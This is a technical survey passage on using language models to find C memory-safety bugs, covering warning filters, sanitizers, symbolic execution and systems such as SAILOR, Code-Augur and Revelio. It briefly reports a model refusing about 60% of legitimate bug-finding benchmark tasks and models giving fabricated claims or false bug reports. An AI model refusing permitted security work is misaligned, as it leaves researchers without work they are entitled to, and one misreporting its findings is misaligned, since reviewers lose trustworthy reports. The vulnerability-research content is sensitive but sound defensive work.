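BugLens with GPT-5.5 leaves 59 warnings to review, 26 of them real, while EVIDENT leaves 98, including all 40 real ones. A reviewer who reads EVIDENT's 39 extra warnings therefore finds 14 more bugs. At Kosman's three minutes per warning, this would take about two hours, although kernel warnings probably take longer. BugLens has higher overall accuracy, 76.5% to 71%, but accuracy is a poor guide here because it weights a needless warning and a missed bug equally.

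EVIDENT may not keep every real bug in other code, even though it kept all 40 in this test. A system that discards 7% of real bugs would have about a 5% chance of keeping all 40. All but one of the 40 came from Suture, and the team debugged the three checks on these same 200 warnings, though with a different model. The checks also look only for known kinds of harness error.

Two variations show that the restrictions on the model matter. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values without any checks, the system discarded nine real bugs. When GPT-5.5 received Eva's results from the full system and made the final decision, it discarded four real bugs and slightly fewer false alarms than Eva did. In three of the four cases, it had reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers.

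EVIDENT costs about $0.50 and takes about ten minutes per warning with GPT-5.5. It failed to remove 58 false alarms. In many of these cases, Eva was not precise enough, or it relied on a simplified model of a function that the driver calls.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A model's verdicts can be accurate even when its reasoning is poor. A model that dismissed all 251 of Suture's warnings would be right 90% of the time and find no bugs. A model that dismisses a warning whenever the code contains a check will usually be right, but it will miss the bugs that get past a faulty check.

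In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts read the explanations four models gave for their verdicts on 64 functions with a use-after-free bug and on the fixed versions of those functions. The paper reports that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims.

That rate is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. GPT-5.5 made unverifiable claims in 19% of its answers and cited outside knowledge, such as a known CVE, in 2%. Claude Sonnet 5 made unverifiable claims in 34% of its answers and cited outside knowledge in 44%, and 61% of those citations were wrong. The 60% figure may therefore reflect the behavior of one model more than that of all four.

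The models identified the correct type of bug in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. They correctly labeled many more of these functions as vulnerable without finding the bug.

In a constructed example, a function removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry, and then writes the entry's name to a log, which is a use after free. An outdated comment suggests that the removal step already frees the entry. A model relied on the comment and reported the wrong line as the bug. Its verdict of "use after free" was correct, but a developer who followed its explanation could change the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

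Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a structured record of each pointer, each change in the state of its memory, and the path on which the change happens. Their system, VERA, uses fixed rules to check most of the record against the code. Flaws in the record barely helped predict whether the verdict was right. Wrong changes of state appeared in 39% of records, both when the verdict was correct and when it was incorrect. Contradictions between the record and the verdict were slightly more common when the verdict was correct, at 64% against 59%, though some of these may be mistakes in filling in a demanding form.

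These tests gave models functions or slices, not analyzer warnings. A warning already names the type of bug and the line, so models should confuse one bug with another less often. But GPT-5.5's mistakes about integers in the EVIDENT test show that bad reasoning also affects decisions about warnings. Dismissing a real bug is the worst mistake, because people normally read only the warnings the model keeps.

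Asking another model to review the explanation may not help much. A model that judged free-form explanations as a whole found no error in 87% of the cases where VERA had found one. The comparison is imperfect because VERA examined the structured records, while the model judge examined separate explanations of the same code.

Several models can also agree because they all lack the same information. Madugula's *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* describes a nine-stage pipeline that the network-security company SonicWall has used on a large C codebase since mid-2025. Claude Sonnet reads each file and suggests possible bugs. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1 check the suggestions, and o1 also receives every definition the function depends on. An agent then searches the whole codebase, and developers get tickets for the remaining findings.

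Madugula illustrates this with a made-up function that encodes text for a web page. One character can become seven, and the function does not check whether the output fits. All three models classified it as vulnerable. The agent then looked up the 11 places that call the function and found that each reserves nine bytes per character, so the output cannot overflow. Madugula considers agreement between models useful for removing invented code paths, but does not report how many bugs were found or provide a controlled comparison.

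### Bugs that the analyzer never flagged

SonicWall's pipeline starts with a model's suggestions because a filter can only remove warnings. Vulnhalla, BugLens and EVIDENT cannot find a bug that the analyzer did not flag, however good the model is. If the analyzer flags a share A of the bugs in a program and the filter keeps a share F of those, the two together find

A × F

of the bugs. The best analyzer in the study by Lipp and colleagues flagged 53% of known vulnerabilities under the most lenient scoring. BugLens with GPT-5.5 kept 26 of 40 real bugs, or 65%. If both rates applied to the same program, the combination would find about 34%, and even a perfect filter would find only 53%.

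Looser rules can raise A, but they also produce more warnings. A model makes this more practical because it can read many warnings that no person would have time for. noperator did this with a permissive use-after-free query, which flagged a kernel bug that CodeQL's standard queries had missed. Someone still has to write a query for each kind of mistake.

GitHub's Security Lab first used a language model to sort warnings and later let it suggest its own. In January 2026, GitHub described "taskflows", which divide the review of a CodeQL warning into short tasks. The model collects facts, with a file and line number for each, and compares them with causes of false alarms that the researchers know from experience. It then writes a report for a person to check. The lab found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way in roughly five months, without running any of the code. However, the warnings concerned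 JavaScript and automated build scripts, not C.

For the later version, the Security Lab no longer wanted to limit itself to particular types of vulnerability. In one task, the model suggests likely problems in each part of a program. In another, it starts afresh and tries to verify them. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, published in March 2026, the model suggested 1,003 problems in more than 40 repositories and judged 139 of them real. After removing duplicates, the researchers reviewed 91. They rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, which left 19 worth reporting.

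Only three of the 1,003 suggestions concerned memory safety, and the model judged none of them real. Most of the repositories were in languages that prevent memory errors, so this is a weak test of how well the taskflows find such bugs. But GitHub also suspects the taskflows are not very good at finding them, and proposes giving the model other tools, such as fuzzers.

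## Confirming a suspected bug by running the program

GitHub's taskflows never ran the code they analyzed, so people had to check each finding by reading the code. For memory errors, a more direct test is to run the program with a sanitizer and see whether it reports an invalid access. The result is independent of a model's judgment but still depends on how the sanitizer checks memory and how the test calls the program.

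### How AddressSanitizer checks an access

AddressSanitizer sets aside a region called shadow memory, which records the bytes that the program may access. As Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) explain in *AddressSanitizer*, one shadow byte describes an aligned group of eight program bytes. It holds 0 if the program may use all eight, a number from 1 to 7 if it may use only that many from the start of the group, and a negative number if it may use none. The shadow byte for an address is at

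(address >> 3) + offset

where `>> 3` shifts the address right by three bits, which divides it by eight and drops the remainder. The offset is a constant that puts shadow memory where the program keeps nothing else.

The compiler inserts a check before each memory access. For an access of one, two or four bytes, the check reads the shadow value k and reports an error if

k ≠ 0 and (address mod 8) + access size > k

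For an eight-byte access, any k other than 0 is an error.

Suppose that a program requests 13 bytes and `malloc` returns the address 4,096 (real addresses are much larger). The shadow memory then looks like this:

| Program bytes | Shadow byte at | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 to 4,103 | 512 + offset | 0 | all eight usable |
| 4,104 to 4,111 | 513 + offset | 5 | first five usable |
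| 4,112 to 4,119 | 514 + offset | negative | none usable |

If the program reads one byte at address 4,109, just past the end of the block, AddressSanitizer looks up shadow byte 513 + offset and finds the value 5. It then adds the size of the read, 1, to the remainder of 4,109 divided by 8, which is 5. The sum is 6, which is greater than the shadow value, so AddressSanitizer reports an out-of-bounds read. For a one-byte read at 4,108, the last valid address, the sum is 5 and the program continues.

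The negative shadow values come from two changes to memory allocation. AddressSanitizer surrounds every heap block with guard zones that the program should never touch, each at least 32 bytes long in the 2012 version. The compiler adds similar zones around local and global variables. When the program frees a block, AddressSanitizer marks all of it as unusable and holds it in a queue for a while, so that `malloc` does not immediately reuse the memory. A use after free during that time hits a negative shadow value.

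AddressSanitizer catches the toy decoder's bug at the start of the second row because the guard zone begins there.

A program typically takes twice as long to run with AddressSanitizer's checks, according to the documentation from LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool. The program stops at the first error, because memory may be corrupt after that and later reports could be misleading. LLVM does not expect false positives, except from some checks on C++ containers.

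### What the other sanitizers add

AddressSanitizer does not detect uninitialized reads, which could occur in the toy decoder if the file ended early. MemorySanitizer detects them by tracking which values the program has set. It reports an error when, for example, the program uses an uninitialized value to choose a branch or as an address (LLVM, *MemorySanitizer*).

MemorySanitizer has to track every write to memory. If a library compiled without it fills a buffer, the tool may still treat the buffer as uninitialized and report a false error. According to a comment in LLVM's *MemorySanitizer.cpp*, the tool's source code, users must therefore either compile everything with the checks, including system libraries, or add the checks to already compiled programs by other means. This makes the tool much harder to use on a large project.

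Besides signed integer overflow, LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* lists checks for the use of a null pointer and for array indexes that are too large where the compiler knows the array's size. An optional check for unsigned overflow would flag the toy decoder's multiplication itself. But many programs let unsigned numbers wrap on purpose, as the Linux clock counter does, so a report from this check is not necessarily a bug.

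| Sanitizer | Main errors reported | Typical cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | out-of-bounds access, use after free | 2 times slower |
| MemorySanitizer | use of uninitialized values | 3 times slower |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | signed overflow, null pointers, some array indexes | small |

### What sanitizers miss

AddressSanitizer cannot report an error in code that never ran, and it can also miss an invalid access that does happen.

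AddressSanitizer places guard zones around whole objects, not around the fields inside them. If a structure holds a 16-byte name followed by a length, writing a 17th byte to the name changes the length, but AddressSanitizer reports nothing because both fields belong to the same valid block. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer may catch the mistake if the program writes to the name through an array index, but not if it copies data there through an ordinary pointer.

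An out-of-bounds access can also go undetected if it lands beyond the guard zone. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a 100-byte block near a 1,000-byte block. A write to position 500 of the first could land inside the second, which the shadow memory marks as accessible. Larger guard zones make this less likely but use more memory.

The queue of freed blocks has a fixed size. In another of the paper's examples, a program frees one megabyte, then allocates and frees 256 megabytes, which pushes the first block out of the queue. If a new allocation reuses that memory, an access through the old pointer looks valid.

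The check can also miss a write that starts inside a block and ends outside it. If a four-byte write starts at position 6 of an eight-byte block, its last two bytes fall outside, but the check passes because the shadow value for the first group is 0. Serebryany and colleagues knowingly accepted this gap because every solution they considered slowed down ordinary accesses.

A run without an AddressSanitizer report is only weak evidence that a suspected bug is false, because the tool can miss real bugs. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) describes one that it missed during one of the company's security audits. The company then contributed dozens of changes to LLVM, and AddressSanitizer can now detect that bug.

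### Symbolic execution: solving for a failing case

A sanitizer can confirm a suspected bug only when the program runs with input values that trigger the error. A fuzzer guesses these values, while symbolic execution runs the program with symbols in place of actual inputs and collects the conditions that hold along each path. A solver, such as Z3, which MemHint uses, then looks for actual values that satisfy those conditions and cause the error.

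In the toy decoder, the width w and the height h would be symbols. The allocated block has

S = (4 × w × h) mod 2³²

bytes, and the second row normally ends 8 × w bytes from its start. The solver therefore looks for a w and an h of at least 2 such that 8w > S. The picture described earlier, with a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,385, is one solution, because 524,288 is greater than 262,144. With a working limit of 10,000 pixels, the product never wraps, so S = 4wh. That is at least 8w whenever h is at least 2, and there is no solution. The solver would show that the second row is safe in the repaired decoder.

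The difficulty is the number of paths, which can double at each branch that depends on a symbol. The toy decoder's loop alone adds a path for every possible height. People have therefore usually written a harness for each target that starts the analysis close to the interesting code and leaves out the rest. Writing one takes detailed knowledge of the project.

### SAILOR: a model that writes the harnesses

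Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, give this job to a language model. Their system, SAILOR, appeared in April 2026. It works as follows:

1. CodeQL searches the project with 34 queries, 21 of which the team wrote. For each warning, SAILOR records the line, the suspected error and the checks nearby.
2. GPT-5 reads the surrounding code and writes a harness. The harness creates the data that the function needs and makes the suspicious values symbolic, such as the length of a copy. GPT-5 also writes a shortened version of the code, with simple stand-ins for functions that don't seem to matter.
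3. KLEE, an open-source symbolic execution tool, runs the harness for up to five minutes. If the harness does not compile or KLEE does not reach the suspicious line, GPT-5 gets the reason and tries again, for up to 60 turns in all.
4. If KLEE finds a memory error, it produces actual values that cause it. SAILOR puts these into the harness, connects the harness to the unmodified library compiled with AddressSanitizer, and runs it.

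SAILOR counts a bug as confirmed only if AddressSanitizer reports an error inside the project's own code. This check is necessary because KLEE analyzed a language model's shortened copy of the code, and an error there may not exist in the real library.

The team tested SAILOR on 10 C and C++ projects with 6.8 million lines of code.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| CodeQL warnings | 87,385 |
| Memory errors found by KLEE | 1,345 |
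| Crashes in the unmodified code | 421 |
| Distinct crash locations | 379 |

The team counts the 379 as previously unknown vulnerabilities. MuPDF, a library for displaying documents, had 141 of them, FFmpeg 78, libpng 21, LibTIFF 14 and libxml2 11. SAILOR found none in curl, OpenSSL or SQLite, although it used 37% of its tokens on them. GPT-5 never produced a working harness for OpenSSL because OpenSSL's internal types and setup steps were too complicated.

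Replaying KLEE's errors in the real library ruled out 69% of them. Of those ruled out, 19 were crashes in GPT-5's stand-in code, and the other 905 did not recur for other reasons. Replay is even more important with a weaker model. On LibTIFF, KLEE found 490 errors with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 71 with GPT-5, but replay confirmed only 12 distinct bugs with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 14 with GPT-5.

### What the ablations show

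Shafiuzzaman and colleagues compared SAILOR with simpler systems. All had to produce a crash in the unmodified code.

| System | Suspected bugs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SAILOR | 1,345 | 379 |
| SAILOR without static analysis | 276 | 31 |
| KLEE with harnesses that GPT-5 wrote in one attempt | 86 | 0 |
| KLEE with harnesses written by people | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5 reading one file at a time | 1,781 | 5 |
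| GPT-5 reading files with CodeQL's warnings | 1,363 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent with full access | 430 | 12 |

Without static analysis, SAILOR confirmed 31 bugs instead of 379. Some of that drop may come from a difference in running time, because the reduced system had ten minutes for each source file and the full system had ten minutes for each warning. With 14,634 files and 87,385 warnings, the full system could have had about six times as long in total. The paper is unclear about this, because it also reports that a filter cut the warnings for binutils, a collection of programming tools, from 19,140 to 1,260 before they reached GPT-5.

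The benefit of static analysis also varied widely between projects. Without it, the system found 31 bugs, all in libxml2 and LibTIFF, and none in the other eight projects. The full system, SAILOR, found only 25 bugs in those two libraries, and none of the 31 was among the 379 it found overall. At least in those two libraries, GPT-5 chose good places to look without CodeQL, and running both versions would have more than doubled the number of bugs found there, from 25 to 56.

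The team also concludes that repeated revision is essential, because harnesses written in one attempt confirmed no bugs. But in that test GPT-5 also had no CodeQL warnings and saw only the descriptions of the library's public functions, so the result does not isolate the effect of revision. It does show that harnesses can produce misleading errors, since all 86 errors that KLEE found were in the harnesses' own setup code.

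### Where the replay enters the program

SAILOR runs a project's "unmodified source", but it may enter that code through a function that outside programs can't call directly. By default, it searches upward from the suspicious function for the nearest caller that other source files can use, though the model may choose a different starting point. That caller is often internal to the project, so programs that use the library may be unable to call it directly.

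In the paper's main example, from binutils, the harness calls an internal function of the linker. It builds the structures that the linker normally fills in and sets the suspicious length to the value that KLEE calculated. This shows that the function fails on that data, but not that any file could make the linker produce it. The agent that tested LibTIFF with codebadger left the same question open when its test program set the column offset itself.

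The binutils example has another weakness. KLEE predicted an out-of-bounds write, but in the replay AddressSanitizer reported an out-of-bounds read at an earlier line of the same function. SAILOR still recorded the bug as confirmed. The read may be a second real bug, or the harness may have set up some other data incorrectly.

The team also reproduced 251 of the 421 crashes by fuzzing, but this result is inconclusive. The fuzzer started from KLEE's values for the harness variables, not from complete image or program files, so it was probably calling the same internal functions. The other 170 crashes, including all 29 in libpng, needed several fields of a structure to have exact values.

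The 379 are therefore better described as places where a function crashes on data that a harness constructed. Some are surely vulnerabilities, but the paper doesn't report how many the maintainers accepted, because disclosure was still under way. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is also less one-sided than 379 to 12, because the agent's 12 bugs were in functions at the edge of each library, where an outside program is more likely to supply the values.

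Symbolic execution can also start at the program's entry point, as in *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* by Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026). A model marks suspicious lines, and KLEE prioritizes paths toward them and exits loops that contain none. The team then replays KLEE's test cases on the real program with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer.

In five ten-hour runs on each of 11 programs, this system found 87 distinct violations, while KLEE's built-in random path selection found 81. Some of the violations may be harmless because the replay included the optional check for unsigned overflow. Starting execution at the program's entry point removes most doubts about whether an error is reachable, but it finds far fewer errors than SAILOR's direct calls.

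### Code-Augur: testing the judgment that code is safe

SAILOR and agents that run a program to check their own bug reports test suspected bugs, but they don't test the model's decisions that the remaining code is safe. In *CODE-AUGUR*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) argue that many missed bugs come from mistakes in those decisions.

The agent Code-Augur has to write down the assumption behind each judgment that code is safe. It inserts the assumption into the source code as an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. In the toy decoder, a model might judge the loop safe because it assumes `size` is the full number of bytes in the picture. Code-Augur would assert that `size` equals the true product of the width, the height and 4.

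A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes the assertion fail. This is easier than causing a memory error, because the assertion fails as soon as the multiplication wraps, even if no memory error follows. For many numeric comparisons, the fuzzer also measures how close each run came to breaking the condition and keeps inputs that come closer. Ordinary fuzzers lack this guidance, which is one reason the fuzzers in the Magma tests often reached faulty code without triggering the bug.

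When an assertion fails, the model decides whether the program has a bug or the assumption was too strict. If the assumption was too strict, the model corrects it and the fuzzer starts again. In the benchmark tests, Code-Augur could report a bug only if it had an input that entered at the program's outer boundary, rather than through a direct call to an internal function.

Assertions can find more than a sanitizer does, as in gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. It kept satellite data in a 184-entry array. Code-Augur asserted that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, but more than ten drivers copied that number straight from a receiver's message.

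After an earlier crash report, gpsd's developers had limited one loop that reads the array. That stopped the out-of-bounds access in the report, but the excessive satellite count was still in memory and other loops still relied on it, so the assertion kept failing. Over four months, the developers limited the count in about ten drivers. They also learned that one kind of receiver can report 230 satellites, so the limit of 184 was too low, and they enlarged the array.

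Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur on 63 known bugs, most of them in C and C++ programs. They compared it with the general coding agent Claude Code and with Atlantis, which won a US government competition for automated bug-finding systems. Each had four hours and up to $100 per task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

| System | Known bugs found | Additional bugs found | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
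| Code-Augur | 41 of 63 | 76 | $45 |
| Claude Code | 42 of 63 | 38 | $16 |
| Atlantis | 34 of 61 | 31 | $74 |

Code-Augur outperformed Claude Code only in the number of additional bugs it found. Of its 76 additional bugs, 37 came from four versions of gpsd, so the table may count the same mistake more than once. Code-Augur also cost nearly three times as much, and Luo and colleagues do not report what Claude Code would have found with two more runs.

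In that test, 54 of Code-Augur's 117 findings came from the model only reading the code, 45 from broken assertions and 18 from ordinary fuzzing crashes. The assertions clearly contributed, but the team did not run the system without them to see how many of the 45 it would still have found. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, broken assertions produced a smaller share of the findings because the model had trouble maintaining its assumptions through a long task.

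Code-Augur also found 22 previously unknown bugs in seven other audits of widely used projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16. Nine of the 22 are out-of-bounds accesses, all in gpsd, whose developers have fixed eight. Many of the others are not memory errors.

### What a crash does not settle

A sanitizer report shows that an invalid access happened in one run. Whether that access is a vulnerability depends on how the run was produced and what the access could do.

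The test may have caused the crash by breaking the rules for calling a function. For example, C's `strlen`, which measures a string, requires a valid string that ends in a zero byte. If a caller passes anything else, `strlen` may crash, and the caller is at fault. At least three of the five bugs that GPT-5 found by reading single files in the SAILOR tests are of this kind. The harness passed a negative size to LibTIFF functions that do little more than copy or fill memory. Standard C functions such as `memcpy` also fail when given a negative size, and programmers don't consider that a bug in them.

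The harness itself may also be faulty. It may bypass checks that the real program makes, allocate a structure that is too small, or skip a required setup step. SAILOR requires the crash to occur inside the library, which rules out crashes in the harness's own code but not crashes in the library caused by bad data from the harness.

Even a crash that real input can cause may do little harm. Operating systems normally keep the addresses around zero unusable, so a program that dereferences a null pointer crashes. This is a nuisance in a tool that someone runs on one file, but in a server it may let an outsider interrupt the service for everyone. A null pointer can do more harm if the program adds a large enough offset to it, because the result can refer to valid memory. Of SAILOR's 421 crashes, AddressSanitizer classed 53 only as segmentation faults, a category that covers null pointer dereferences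 and other accesses to unusable addresses.

Whether a crash is a security problem also depends on who controls the input. SAILOR found 62 crashes in the software for SELinux, a Linux security system that follows rules in policy files. Those files normally come from the computer's administrator, who already controls the machine. Code-Augur begins each audit by having a model write down what an attacker is assumed to control and which failures count. It then rejects findings outside those limits, though the model's description can be wrong too.

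### 372 reports for one maintainer

Reports backed by a sanitizer can be very reliable when the harnesses are good. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 such reports for radare2, a toolkit for examining compiled programs. It has more than a million lines of code, and pancake maintains it almost alone as a hobby. The reports came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that uses the company's Mythos model. The scanner built radare2 with AddressSanitizer, ran it and checked its own findings. The reports included crash logs, steps to reproduce the problems and proposed patches.

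After testing every report, pancake could "spot no false positives in that batch", even though radare2 had already been through years of static analysis and fuzzing, and pancake had fixed all the bugs from an earlier OpenAI scan that year. By contrast, about two-thirds of Kosman's static-analysis warnings from CodeQL were false, even after a model filtered them.

"No false positives" here means that the 372 reported problems were real, not that they were all serious memory errors. They also included command injection, information leaks, logic errors and inputs that make the program request too much memory. The account has no count by type or severity, and pancake had to decide which ones to fix first.

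Fixing the bugs was harder than confirming them. Many of the proposed patches removed the symptom but not its cause, conflicted with the program's design, or left similar bugs in nearby code. The first gpsd patch had the same problem. With help from several models, pancake fixed about 200 of the reported bugs in four days, and used the reports to search for related mistakes. The list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. Each finding then had to be assessed for impact, traced to the change that introduced it and described in an advisory, so pancake built a separate tool to manage that work.

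## Reading every file cheaply, then confirming the best candidates

Testing a suspected bug usually takes far more work than suggesting one. In an experiment in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), agents spent about 40% of their effort on decoys planted in the code and confirmed 39% to 60% fewer real vulnerabilities on the same budget. Revelio, which Hou and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in June 2026, therefore divides the work between two models. A cheap model looks for possible bugs in one source file at a time, and a stronger one tests only the most promising.

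### How Revelio works

Revelio begins with a light static analysis that lists function parameters for which it finds no check. Suppose the toy decoder's loop is in a separate function that receives `width` and never compares it with anything. Revelio would list `width` as unchecked, but this is only a hint, because the calling function may already have rejected large widths. The team kept the analysis shallow to give the model a few short hints instead of a long list of warnings.

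The rest of the process has six steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap Anthropic model, reads a source file together with the hints and a test harness that leads to the file. It summarizes the file and suggests five possible memory errors.
2. A model judges each suspicion: whether outside data can cause the error, how severe it would be, and which sanitizer would report it.
3. Revelio merges suspicions that describe the same mistake. An agent then searches the repository for reasons why the error could not happen, such as an earlier check.
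4. Revelio uses symbol tables to find the harnesses that contain the suspicious function, and ranks the remaining suspicions by severity, confidence and reachability.
5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, tries to write an input that makes a harness trigger a sanitizer report. It gets up to five attempts per suspicion and sees the output of each.
6. Revelio runs the final input again in a new process, and reports the bug only if the sanitizer does.

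The second step is meant to drop errors, like codebadger's LibTIFF bug, that happen only when a calling program breaks a function's rules.

Unlike SAILOR's model, Revelio's must use an existing harness and may not change it. A crash is therefore better evidence that outside data can cause the error, though not proof. But Revelio cannot test a project that has no harness.

### Nineteen bugs for $300

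In tests on seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for five to eight years, Revelio found 19 previously unknown bugs. It took a median of 65 minutes per project, and the models cost $300 in total, or about $16 per bug. Maintainers fixed 10 of the bugs within about two weeks. The other nine were in three projects whose maintainers had not yet responded.

Eight of the 19 bugs are integer overflows or underflows. The fuzzers that Hassler and colleagues tested did poorly on calculation errors, which suggests that Revelio complements fuzzing. Seven of the 19 have a standard severity score of high or critical, but the team estimates that about half are minor, for example because they only crash the program. Revelio also found 16 null-pointer bugs, which the team left out of the count and reported to the projects as ordinary bugs.

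Hou and colleagues' project page gives the same $300 and 19 findings as the paper, but for nine projects at $18 to $46 each, while the paper lists seven at $29 to $62. Neither account explains the difference. The paper lists at least one bug in every project, which would be less impressive if the team had also scanned two others and found nothing.

### CyberGym, the benchmark

To measure how many bugs Revelio misses, the team took programs with known bugs from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection built from OSS-Fuzz's records. CyberGym has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, and the median codebase has about 387,000 lines.

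In the benchmark's main task, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the bug, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input must cause a sanitizer report in the old version and none in the fixed version. This rules out inputs that trigger some other bug that the fix did not touch. CyberGym has four levels of difficulty:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
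| 0 | the vulnerable code |
| 1 | also a description of the bug (the main task) |
| 2 | also the chain of function calls at the crash |
| 3 | also the fix and the fixed code |

In the first tests, in 2025, GPT-5 had the best result on the main task, at 22%. The older GPT-4.1 triggered only 3.5% of the bugs at level 0.

Some inputs crashed the fixed versions too. Wang and colleagues examined these inputs and found 18 incomplete fixes and nine unknown vulnerabilities. They then let agents search 431 current projects freely, and the agents found another 25.

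Later models do much better without a description. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole project and asked them to find, trigger and repair a bug. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 66% of 920 tasks, but fixed the benchmark's intended bug in only 22%. With no limit on cost, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 63% and 26%. The lower figures understate what the models can find, because an agent could stop after any one bug.

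### Revelio against three coding agents

Hou and colleagues compared Revelio with three general coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Berkeley's Sorcar. Scanning 100 whole projects with each would have cost too much, so they told every system which source file contained the known bug. The systems could still read the rest of the code.

| System | Bugs found | Known bugs found (of 100) | Claims that failed | Cost per bug found | Total cost |
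|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 69 | 0 of 175 | $9.10 | $1,590 |
| Claude Code | 55 | 53 | 52 of 107 | $16.20 | $890 |
| Codex | 39 | 39 | 58 of 97 | $8.96 | $350 |
| Sorcar | 31 | 31 | 12 of 43 | $6.27 | $190 |

Revelio found the most bugs by either measure, but most of its lead comes from additional bugs in the same files, where it found 106 and the three agents together found two. The agents were told to find every memory error, but Claude Code and Codex claimed only about one bug per project, so they probably stopped early. Of the known bugs, Revelio found 69 and Claude Code found 53.

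Revelio spent nearly twice as much in total as Claude Code and more than four times as much as Codex, based on the number of bugs each found and the cost per bug. For each *known* bug, Revelio cost about $23, Claude Code $17, Codex $9 and Sorcar $6. A fairer test would have run the agents again until they had spent as much as Revelio. Claude Code was also at a disadvantage because its newest model, Opus 4.7, refused about 60% of the tasks, and the team used Opus 4.6 for those.

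Revelio has no false positives because it reports a bug only after a sanitizer has confirmed it, and a claim counted as false if its input did not reproduce an error. Applying the same filter to the coding agents would also reduce their false positives to zero, and they would still have 55, 39 and 31 bugs. Confirmation is very useful to people reading the reports, but the lack of false positives doesn't show that Revelio's models judge code more accurately.

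The 100 test cases include all ten that the team had used to choose the settings for Revelio and the agents, and one of those appears twice. The overlap probably matters little. If the results from the ten carried over to the full test, Revelio found 60 of the other 90 known bugs and Claude Code found 45.

Hou and colleagues write that, if CyberGym is representative, agents are close to solving memory-error detection. A fuzzer had already found every bug in CyberGym through an existing harness, so Revelio's 69% is weak evidence of how well it finds bugs that fuzzers and their harnesses cannot reach. Its 19 new bugs are better evidence, though nobody knows how many others it missed in the same projects.

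The models might also have seen old bugs from CyberGym in training. To test this, the team used ten vulnerabilities that became public after every model had been released. Revelio found nine of them, Claude Code seven, Codex six and Sorcar two, so memorization does not seem to explain Revelio's results. Revelio reported 31 bugs in total, but four of the ten vulnerabilities are in two source files, so this number may count some bugs twice.

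### Testing the parts

The team also asked whether good instructions alone could produce Revelio's results. It tested four setups, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten CyberGym projects:

| Setup | Bugs found | Known bugs found | False claims | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple instruction to find and confirm bugs | 6 | 6 of 10 | 33% | $16.74 |
| Instructions that describe the two stages | 7 | 6 of 10 | 22% | $14.67 |
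| Instructions that also require a written list of suspicions between stages | 11 | 6 of 10 | 31% | $10.57 |
| The full Revelio system | 14 | 8 of 10 | 0% | $8.43 |

The setups had similar total costs, between $100 and $118, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the coding agents. The team concludes that instructions are not enough and that the program has to enforce the stages. However, recall improved by only two bugs across ten projects.

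Other tests on the same ten projects show how much the results vary by chance. The model found 17 bugs with five attempts per suspicion but only 13 with ten, although more attempts should find at least as many. The reported rates and costs indicate that both runs started from the same 32 suspicions, so the difference must have arisen while the model was trying to confirm them. This chance drop of four bugs is larger than the last increase in the table, from 11 to 14.

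None of the tests measures the effect of the static analysis on its own. The last step in the table adds several things at once, including separate scans of each file and independent confirmation. The other tests vary the number of suspicions, the number of attempts and the models. Nobody has reported what happens when Revelio runs without the hints about unchecked parameters, so their effect is unknown.

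The choice of model for the second stage matters. Revelio found three bugs with Haiku in both stages, 17 with Haiku reading and Sonnet confirming, and 14 with Sonnet in both. The reported figures show no saving from using Haiku to read. They imply that the first stage cost about $46 with either model, even though Sonnet's tokens cost three times as much. Sonnet may have used far fewer tokens, or the reported costs may be wrong.

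### How much code $300 pays for

According to the project page, Revelio can "take advantage of cheap tokens to examine everything". The token counts make this doubtful for the largest projects.

| Project | Lines of code | Input tokens, first stage | Total cost | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnsmasq (network services) | 25,000 | 6.4 million | $51 | 1 |
| OpenEXR (images) | 58,000 | 3.8 million | $34 | 2 |
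| assimp (3D models) | 125,000 | 6.3 million | $42 | 1 |
| cairo (2D graphics) | 176,000 | 5.2 million | $39 | 5 |
| The Sleuth Kit (disk forensics) | 218,000 | 7.2 million | $62 | 3 |
| libheif (images) | 559,000 | 3.0 million | $29 | 5 |
| Poppler (PDF) | 911,000 | 5.0 million | $42 | 2 |

Poppler is 36 times the size of dnsmasq, but its first stage used fewer input tokens. At 8 tokens per line, roughly the rate in the kernel directory that noperator measured, reading Poppler once would take about 7.3 million tokens. The first stage used only 5.0 million, including those spent filtering the suspicions. The libheif scan used 3.0 million tokens, while reading all of libheif once would take about 4.5 million. The dnsmasq first stage used enough tokens to read the whole program about 30 times.

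Prompt caching does not explain the gap. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, but the reported costs match the full price of the listed tokens, so they can include almost no charges for cached text.

The benchmark results also support this. The first stage cost about $4.60 for a single file in the ten-project tests. It cost $11.70 for all of Poppler, which would pay for two or three files at that rate.

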